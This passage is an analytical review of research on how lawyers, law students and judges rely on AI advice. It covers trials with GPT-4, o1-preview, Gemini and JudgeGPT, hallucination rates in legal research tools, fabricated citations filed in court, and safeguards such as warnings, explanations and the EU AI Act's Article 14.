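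People who already do well have less to gain from AI advice. A specialist who is right 95% of the time alone can improve by at most 5 points, so if wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 30 points, the system must be right more than about 86% of the time to help her. If her expertise limits that drop to 5 points, the system must be right more than half the time. Someone who copies every answer benefits only if the system is more accurate than they are alone.

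The formula gives all errors equal weight. If an error caused by wrong advice is three times as bad as one that right advice prevents, perhaps because it leads to court sanctions, h is multiplied by three and the break-even point in the oven case rises from 60% to 82%. The formula also leaves out any time the lawyer saves.

### Quality, speed and accuracy

Most experiments comparing legal work with and without AI measure AI's average effect, not b and h separately. Many come from overlapping groups of researchers around Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and use law students as participants.

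In the earliest of these studies, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. It helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class improved greatly, while those at the top did worse. With the best prompts, GPT-4 alone also outscored the average student who had access to it, so the students were not getting all the help it could give.

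Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomised trial in which 60 students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. GPT-4 saved time on all four tasks but hardly changed the grades. Before seeing their grades, the students correctly identified the tasks on which it had helped most. This is some evidence that people can tell where a system is useful, but not that they can spot its wrong answers.

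*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later systems, both from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem before answering, while Vincent AI, a legal research tool, retrieves sources and bases its answers on them. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives detailed results from an earlier version of the paper, which covered 127 students and six tasks.

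AI assistance can also highlight or summarize text instead of proposing an answer. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked 206 law students to find passages in legal complaints and judge the complaints' quality. Some students saw passages highlighted by AI, some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw both, and the rest had no help.

| Experiment | Assistance | Quality | Time |
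|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Between 0.07 points lower and 0.24 higher on a 4-point scale | 12% to 32% less |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | o1-preview | 10% to 28% better on four of six tasks | 12% to 28% less on five of six tasks |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Vincent AI | 8% to 15% better | 14% to 37% less on five of six tasks |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Highlighting | No measured loss | 30% less |
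| Nielsen and colleagues | Summary | No change | No change |

The newer systems clearly improved the students' work but did not always make it more accurate. The Schwarcz trial graded accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Michigan Law, 2025), and most of the improvement was in the last three. LawNext reports mixed evidence on accuracy, with a gain only when students used o1-preview on a task that depended on a single document. An AI memo that applied the wrong rule to the oven sale could still score well for organisation, clarity and professionalism.

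The students also missed some hallucinations, or false statements made up by the AI. Their finished work contained 11 in about 250 assignments done with o1-preview and three in about 250 done with Vincent AI (two assignments per student with each system). These rates are low, but they cover only one kind of error.

In the experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, highlighting combined with a summary saved less time than highlighting alone. Highlighting leaves the conclusion to the reader, so it may carry less risk of commission errors than a case solution. It could still cause omission errors if readers skip the text that isn't highlighted. The researchers found no loss of quality, but the students were looking for passages in one document, and a lawyer also has to notice what the document doesn't contain. Two of the four researchers worked at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools.

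### Reasoning after the AI is gone

A lawyer who prepares a case with AI may later have to discuss it in court or with a client, without time to consult the AI. In autumn 2025, Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, tested whether early use of AI leaves people less able to reason alone. The participants were about 100 upper-level law students, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*.

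The students worked on servitudes over personal property, which are restrictions that bind later owners of goods. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes four tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the rule, based on five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
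| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The early-AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, and these students finished in about 61 minutes on average, compared with about 70 for the control group. According to the abstract, reprinted in *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), their comprehension was no worse after they lost access to AI and they wrote better second memos, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse.

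In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview, Schwarcz says the early-AI group's later advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of the first memo. Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped these students understand the law, and that this understanding carried over to their later work.

The early-AI group's better notes may also explain its result, because students could consult their first memo while writing the second. Accounting for the quality of those notes can't show whether the students understood the law better or just had a better summary in front of them. The multiple-choice test measures understanding more cleanly because nobody had notes, but the reported result there is only that AI did no harm. The difference may not matter much for a lawyer who can take the memo into a meeting, but it matters more when a judge asks a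 question the memo doesn't answer.

The experiment also tested a careful way of using AI. The researchers told students to have Gemini combine the sources into a rule, then read the sources, check the answer and ask follow-up questions. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the material. One of the researchers replied that the sources were only 12 pages long and that a trial run had shown the time was adequate. The researcher also acknowledged that dividing the work into small, well-defined tasks was artificial and may have helped the AI group. A lawyer who pastes a whole file into a chatbot and asks for an answer might not get the same benefit.

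### When AI revises good work

In the revision task, students with weaker second memos improved them with AI, but some students with stronger memos made theirs worse. Schwarcz had expected AI to help everyone. In the interview, he speculated that the students were tired, had little time and deferred too much to Gemini, which blurred the meaning of carefully chosen words.

If Schwarcz is right, accepting those edits was a form of over-reliance. The formula would also predict this pattern, because revision can improve a good memo only a little but can harm it more. For example, a student who had written that a restriction "probably" binds a later buyer might accept a smoother sentence that leaves out "probably."

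Part of the pattern could have arisen without AI. Grading is imperfect, so the memos with the highest first grades probably include some that graders marked too generously, and those with the lowest include some marked too harshly. If the same memos were graded again without any changes, the top ones would tend to score lower and the bottom ones higher. Every student used Gemini for the revision, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the decline this explains.

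Earlier results are mixed on whether AI generally harms strong performers. The best students did worse with GPT-4 in the exam experiment, but Schwarcz says that o1-preview and Vincent AI helped strong students as well as weak ones. The decline in Minnesota occurred with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than o1-preview and Vincent AI, so an old model can't explain it. The task may matter more, since using AI to rework a finished argument in 20 minutes differs from using it to help with research at the start.

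Schwarcz expects experienced lawyers to get more out of AI than students do, because they are better at judging its output. He has not tested this, since it would mean paying about 100 lawyers for three hours each. But experienced lawyers make fewer errors for AI to correct, so their accuracy would improve more than students' only if their better judgment outweighs the smaller room for improvement.

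### The experiment with Pakistani judges

Judges used AI in their own cases in a much larger experiment. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, roughly half the country's total, to three groups.

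| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Average logins above control group | Average prompts above control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

The targeted course had six 90-minute lectures and assignments in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting. It warned about invented citations and taught judges to check answers against the sources. Judges who were given access without training used the tool much less.

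Courts with more judges in the targeted group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about 20% of a district's judges had received access and training, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The judges didn't report working longer hours.

Mehmood and colleagues made this estimate by comparing changes in districts with more and fewer judges from the first targeted class. They couldn't compare the three groups directly because court records were available only by district and only up to the end of 2024, before the general-training and control groups started. The comparison can't separate the effect of JudgeGPT from that of the course.

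The paper's summary statistics also list an unexplained maximum of 48 for the share of a district's judges who had received targeted training, although a share can't exceed one. This may be a labelling mistake, but if the analysis used that value, one or a few unusual districts could have strongly influenced the estimate. The researchers report that the result holds when they leave out one region at a time, which is somewhat reassuring.

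They found no sign that faster work meant worse decisions, but their measures would miss many wrong ones. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% for a typical increase in exposure. It is too early to know how many decisions higher courts will reverse. A party may not appeal a wrong judgment if its reasons are fluent and convincing, so a steady appeal rate doesn't show that the judges caught JudgeGPT's errors.

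The researchers also had an AI model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the experiment began. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group, though the statistical evidence for a difference is weak. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other (71% and 73%). The trained judges' later opinions also contained more AI-generated text, which could have raised the 59% figure if AI models rate AI writing higher.

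About 55% of the judges in the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, said they frequently used generative AI. Comparisons between judges therefore show the effect of adding JudgeGPT, and the training that came with it, to whatever they already used. They may understate the effect of using AI compared with using none.

### What the judges asked for

JudgeGPT's records show that judges asked for information about the law or procedure in nearly 60% of their prompts. In about a fifth, they asked for help with a task on which they had already made the decisions, such as putting a ruling into clearer language.

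Another fifth delegated a substantial part of the judging by asking JudgeGPT to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance. In a separate, narrower classification, requests to say how a particular case should come out made up about 8% of the average judge's use. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

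Some judges in the experiment asked AI to decide, but they didn't necessarily over-rely on it. A judge might compare the AI's answer with a view already formed and reject it. The records don't show whether judges adopted the answers or whether the answers were right, and the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a wrong answer changed a ruling.

Judges given targeted training used JudgeGPT more to improve text and summarise documents, and less to answer open legal questions, where the course had warned that false answers were especially likely. They also seem to have more often made the decision themselves and asked JudgeGPT to carry it out. But Mehmood and colleagues do not report that training reduced delegation. These judges sent about eight times as many prompts as those with general training, so unless the share of decisions they delegated fell sharply,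 they delegated more in total.

The shift towards summaries carries some risk, because a judge who reads only a summary can make omission errors. The training directed judges towards uses of AI whose output is easier to check, but the experiment didn't measure whether they checked it.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial AI tools from 2024, made by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, on more than 200 legal questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as supporting it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although their makers had promoted them as largely avoiding hallucinations. One tool applied an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had already overruled.

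Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Some of the remaining answers were incomplete or lacked sources rather than wrong. Suppose a right answer raises a lawyer's accuracy by 20 points, a wrong one lowers it by 30, and an incomplete one has no effect. Advice then helps overall if the share of right answers times 20 exceeds the share of wrong answers times 30. Under these assumptions, Lexis+ AI would have raised accuracy by about 8 points, and Westlaw's tool would have lowered it by 1 or 2. These figures are illustrative, because nobody measured the gain or loss for either tool, and the researchers had designed the questions to expose weaknesses.

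The 2024 error rates are out of date. Newer systems made far fewer errors, though on different tasks. The Default Assistant was wrong in about 7% of its recommendations, and GPT-5 made no errors in its choice-of-law cases. Neither figure is an error rate for a commercial research tool, and even a single model's error rate varies greatly with the task. For example, GPT-4.1, the model the Default Assistant was built on, got half of the choice-of-law cases wrong. A law firm therefore needs to test a system on the kind of question its lawyers will ask to find out whether it clears the break-even point.

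### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

As errors become rarer, finding each one takes more work. Suppose that checking a memo takes 30 minutes and always exposes any error. If 20% of memos are wrong, a lawyer finds one error for every two and a half hours of checking, on average. If 2% are wrong, finding one takes 25 hours. A busy lawyer may reasonably conclude that most of the checking is wasted, and a client may refuse to pay for it.

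A lawyer who has read 50 sound memos in a row also has less chance to learn what mistakes look like than one who finds a mistake every week. The ten correct suggestions that the radiologists saw first may have made them less careful, though the experiment had no comparison group that skipped them.

As error rates fall, the remaining errors may also become subtler, because developers can detect and remove invented cases more easily than misapplied rules.

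These are reasons to expect h to rise as systems improve, but a better system can still cause fewer errors overall. In the oven example, a system that is right 80% of the time causes six extra errors per 100 cases. Suppose a better system is right 95% of the time, but lawyers trust it so much that they accept every wrong memo. Accuracy then falls by the full 75 points in cases where the advice is wrong, but those cases are rare enough that wrong advice causes fewer than four extra errors per 100 cases overall. If right advice still adds 20 points, average accuracy is about 15 points higher than it would be without advice.

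## Why checking fails, and which safeguards have been tested

Even an AI system that is rarely wrong gives lawyers some wrong memos, and clients depend on someone catching the errors. Court records contain many instances in which the check failed or never happened. Most involve fabricated citations, which refer to cases that don't exist.

### Fabricated citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 decisions in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The best-known case dates from 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited many cases ChatGPT had made up.

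Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 concerned people who represented themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, similarly attributes 64% of entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. Lee, a barrister, also includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry in the tracker doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

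Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes a recent incident at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales. Its dates come from the High Court's judgment. Police arrested a boy in April 2024 over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. The CPS decided to charge him, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and wrote a record of the decision that cited a 2024 Court of Appeal case, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record in October and found that the case did not exist.

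The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Guardian report. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome. The CPS already required a person to check AI output. It had already admitted in February that one of its lawyers had cited nonexistent rulings in an extradition case.

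The false citation lasted more than five months, and a second prosecutor didn't catch it. Anyone could have exposed it by looking up the case. But the published accounts don't establish whether the prosecutor realised that the answer came from AI, whether she knew that AI invents cases, or how much other work she had that day. They also don't show whether the Chief Crown Prosecutor looked at the citations.

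### What the incidents can show

Automation bias, or trusting the system too much, would explain such a filing. But the document would look the same if the lawyer did not know that the system can invent cases, ran out of time to check, or did not bother to.

The circumstances sometimes rule out ignorance as the reason a lawyer cited invented cases. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that lawyers in the early cases often said they had not known that AI could fabricate information, or had taken it for a legal database such as Westlaw. That was believable in 2023, but not for the Alabama lawyer described by Scientific American, who promised a court not to cite invented cases again and then cited more of them at the end of the next sentence. That lawyer knew about the problem, so automation bias, haste and neglect remain as possible explanations.

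In another case, a Colorado lawyer checked his filing and found the problem before the hearing, but he did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern. Counting the case as over-reliance on AI would miss that he was suspended for dishonesty. Vaquill lists the case among the better-known entries in Charlotin's database.

Withdrawn judicial rulings are just as hard to interpret. R Street, an American think tank, attributes a ruling by the New Jersey judge mentioned earlier and another by a federal judge in Mississippi to automation bias. However, both judges told a US senator in October 2025 that someone on their staff had used AI and that the draft had gone out without the usual review. If so, the problem was the skipped review rather than a judge reading an AI draft and trusting it too much.

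A simple formula shows why the total can't measure how well lawyers check:

number of cases = F × e × u × d

Here F is the number of AI-assisted filings, e is the share in which the AI system produced false material, u is the share of those that the lawyer failed to correct, and d is the share of the uncorrected ones that a court exposed in a decision. Only u concerns checking, and nobody knows F. If American lawyers had made 100,000 AI-assisted filings, the 587 entries involving lawyers would be about 0.6% of them. With 10 million filings, they would be about 0.006%.

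In Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Lawyers took up AI quickly in those years, so the number would have risen even if they checked as carefully as before.

More recently, the worldwide quarterly total has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which means a lower e. If so, lawyers may be checking no better than before. Some of the fall may also disappear as older decisions are found. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in the database in late December 2025, and Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. The remaining cases, about 230 of the current 2,334, are presumably earlier decisions that Charlotin found late.

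Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered", while Lee still regards them as a significant problem. The count is compatible with both views. It also gives almost no information about misapplied rules like the one in the oven case, which are harder to expose.

### Verification drift

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, has proposed that checking can fail because people start out cautious with AI text, then become overconfident in it as they work and come to see checking as less necessary. In an article for LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, he calls this "verification drift" and suggests that it comes from the text's authoritative tone and from errors being mixed in with accurate details.

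The idea came from an assignment in an elective course on law and technology. Students wrote a report on the legal and ethical issues of self-driving vehicles and could use AI. They had practised writing prompts and checking the output, and received feedback. Of the 72 students enrolled, 28 let Alimardani study their work.

Invented sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for a claim it did not contain. One student wrote that self-driving vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas, but the figure in the source applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another correctly reported that a manufacturer's driverless trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material, but added a period, 2021–22, that was not in the source.

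Alimardani's *Borderline disaster*, the academic article on the study, concludes that instruction and guided practice alone may not be enough. That is a fair reading, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so the training may have prevented many other errors. The 28 volunteers may also have differed from their classmates.

The study provides much weaker evidence for drift itself. Alimardani saw the finished assignments and the students' notes on how they had used AI, but did not measure how carefully the students checked at the beginning and at the end. Some may never have checked anything. Alimardani offers drift only as a possible explanation, and his own experience suggests another, that the errors were hard to see. He had not been lulled by weeks of work with the AI system, yet he missed several of the errors when he first read the assignments. He found them only after spending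 several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source.

Coming across fabricated citations may instead make people check more. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across them reported checking more often. But students who check more often also find more fabrications, so the cause could run the other way. The students may also have overstated how much they check.

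To test for drift, experimenters could spread planted errors evenly through a long task and compare the number caught early with the number caught late. They would also need a control group checking a human colleague's text, because people get tired when they check anything for hours.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Lawyers may also skip checks because thorough ones would use up the time that AI saved. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this problem is built into legal practice. Lawyers can't take AI output on trust, because AI systems have no reliable connection to the truth and lawyers can't see how they reach an answer. Lawyers also have overriding duties of honesty, including a duty not to mislead the court, which apply in full when they use AI. The paper concludes that the more efficient AI makes a lawyer, the more the lawyer has to check by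 hand, so the net value of AI is "often negligible".

eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) discusses the argument, which comes down to a subtraction: net value is the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification. Everything then depends on how large that cost is, and Yuvaraj's critics say that he has not measured it.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers check everything anyway, including memos by junior colleagues and drafts by partners. If so, only the extra checking that AI requires should count against it. The article also points out that Yuvaraj has no time measurements from practising lawyers and relies on older studies of hallucination. A commenter objected that checking AI output is different, because textbooks and conventional research lead to real cases, whereas a lawyer can spend a long time looking for an invented case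 before concluding that it doesn't exist.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the oven memo takes three hours to research and write without AI, plus 20 minutes of normal checking. If an AI system drafts it in 20 minutes, using the system saves time as long as checking the draft takes less than three hours. Confirming that the cited cases exist and say what the memo claims might take half an hour. Finding out that the memo should have applied a different statute could require researching the whole question again, which would eliminate most of the time saved.

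Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for omissions and for rules that look right but don't apply, and weakest for answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as the date of the last payment in a long debt file. Law students using the Default Assistant were more accurate and took about a quarter less time on each requirement, including whatever checking they did. Students in the Schwarcz trial also saved substantial time on most tasks, though they let some hallucinations through, and stricter checking would have reduced the time saved. Even so, the results of both studies are hard to reconcile with AI having a net value close to zero in legal work generally.

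Software can make part of the checking easier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, for comparing AI output with real court records. Charlotin has also built a reference checker. These tools work well for catching invented cases, but they could also cause automation bias if a lawyer sees that every citation has passed and takes this as approval of the argument.

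Penalties are supposed to make checking worthwhile. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs them more. For a lawyer who cared only about penalties, that would be true when

C < q × d × L

where C is the cost of checking, q is the chance that the memo contains an error, d is the chance that someone exposes the error, and L is the resulting loss. In Vaquill's count, the median sum in American cases where a lawyer had to pay was $3,000. Suppose that a check costs $300 of the lawyer's time, 2% of memos are wrong, and half of the errors come to light. The expected loss from not checking is then 0.02 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $30. The total loss would have to exceed $30,000 before the check paid for itself.

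A suspension, a negligence claim or the loss of a major client can easily cost that much, and most lawyers also care about their clients. So the argument about sanctions is plausible for invented citations, which opponents and judges can look up. For a misapplied rule in a letter that only the client reads, d is close to zero, and no realistic fine would change the result. Research outside law fits this reasoning. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a study which found that service workers did not validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

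### Warnings about the tool's limits

The easiest safeguard is to tell people that the system can be wrong. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, when sentencing offenders. But it required each score to come with written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool wrongly rates minority offenders as high risk.

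Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They asked 878 American laypeople with jury experience to decide whether to grant bail in past cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language and adding that the tool was not very accurate made essentially no difference.

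Engel and Grgić-Hlača then combined strong graphical warnings with payment for correct answers. Participants followed the advice less often, but they also became worse at predicting who would reoffend, because the warnings led them to sometimes rely on the advice too little instead of too much.

This can happen because a general warning doesn't identify which advice is wrong. Someone who responds by randomly rejecting recommendations from a mostly accurate system, like judge A in the earlier example, makes more errors than someone who follows them all. A warning helps only if it enables people to identify the bad advice or persuades them to look at evidence that does.

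The experiment did not cover lawyers or legal memos, and a score gives a reader little to check. A more specific warning might work better, because a lawyer who reads "this system often applies general contract law to sales of goods" knows which statute to open. To write such a warning, though, someone must first find out where the system fails.

### Explanations and designs that prompt a check

Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude that an AI system's explanations may make it more acceptable to its users but often do not improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Their review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, covers 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Explanations that are very technical or overly simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

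That agrees with Benk and Miller's word-list experiment, in which explanations made people accept answers on less evidence. A lawyer can't avoid the problem by removing the explanation, because the reasons are much of what makes a legal memo useful.

In their review, Romeo and Conti use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, so their conclusions don't distinguish people who follow wrong advice from people who stop monitoring a machine. They also excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on how people use AI.

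Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about getting users to verify. They report that putting more effort into verification made users less complacent about wrong recommendations, and they propose explanations that encourage people to check for themselves. People who check more will naturally catch more errors, but getting busy people to check is harder. An earlier review they cite found that undue trust becomes more likely as verification gets more complex, which suggests making checks easier as well as requiring more of them.

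Designs that demand effort can also be unpopular. In their experiment with meals and carbohydrates, Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. If a law firm buys such a system, its lawyers may go back to an ordinary chatbot.

The Default Assistant made its recommendations easier to check by quoting its evidence, but no group received the recommendations without the quotations, so the trial can't show how much the quotations helped.

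The table covers these safeguards and, for comparison, three that earlier sections discussed.

| Safeguard | Who took part | Effect on reliance | Tested on practising lawyers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-mandated warnings | American laypeople | No change in bail decisions; the strongest version made people less accurate | No |
| Explanations | Participants in 35 studies from several fields | Often no reduction in automation bias | The review's conclusions give no separate result for lawyers |
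| Quotations beside each recommendation | Law students | Not measured separately | No |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Laypeople | Little lasting effect in Agudo's experiments, better results in some others | No |
| Evidence for several answers | Laypeople, doctors and medical students | Mixed | No |
| Training in the use of AI | Law students in Australia, judges in Pakistan | Students still submitted false claims; nobody measured how often judges checked | Judges only, without measuring reliance on wrong advice |

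### What the law demands

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the people overseeing a system must be able "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*) believe this is the first EU legal provision to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

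The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that help judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case. A court's use of AI to propose solutions to cases could therefore come under Article 14, but a law firm's use of AI to obtain a memo for a client generally would not.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, including courts, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The postponement needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, so the current text of the Act will show which date applies.

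Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty falls only on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias also depends on users' workload, training and accountability, which the organisation deploying the system controls. For example, a provider can't decide how much time a court clerk gets for each file. Article 26 requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must address the bias too.

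Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will try to meet the duty simply by telling users that the bias exists. The warning experiment suggests that such a notice would achieve little. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that never tests whether its measures work has not complied. This is a persuasive reading of the article's purpose, but its wording requires only awareness of the bias.

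Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. One wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, and few parties to a lawsuit could afford to stage a controlled experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would rely on expert witnesses, who could check what the overseers had been told and whether time stamps suggest they approved decisions too quickly to have read them.

Deciding which outcome was correct is a further problem in law. Laux and Ruschemeier note that no standard outside legal procedure can establish whether a judicial decision is right. Experimenters face this difficulty when they choose a reference solution, and a claimant would have to overcome it in court.

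The Act may also lead users to trust AI too little. It names over-reliance but not algorithm aversion, so a cautious provider has an incentive to make users doubt its system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that users may then reject correct output, which can harm the people whose cases they decide. They think the Act's choice can be defended as a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

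In the United States, the duty to check falls on the individual lawyer. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which interprets its model rules of professional conduct for generative AI, says that how much verification is needed depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion is guidance, but lawyers are responsible for the contents of any court filing they sign. Some courts have added specific rules. Florida, for example, now requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A brief based on the oven memo could meet this requirement and still be wrong.

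Opinion 512 sensibly limits the burden of checking by letting lawyers concentrate on the tasks where a tool is weak. But Williams argues that lawyers lack the evidence to do this, because they rarely know how often a given tool fails at a given task, and a model's performance can change even when its name stays the same. They must therefore either check everything or accept a significant risk. A certificate that someone reviewed a filing also doesn't show whether the review was any good.

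A firm could run its own test of the tool, but it would have to check many memos. If a tester checks n memos and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than 2% of memos are wrong, it would need about 150 memos in a row without an error. At half an hour each, that is 75 hours of checking for one type of question, and the firm would have to start again after a major update to the model.
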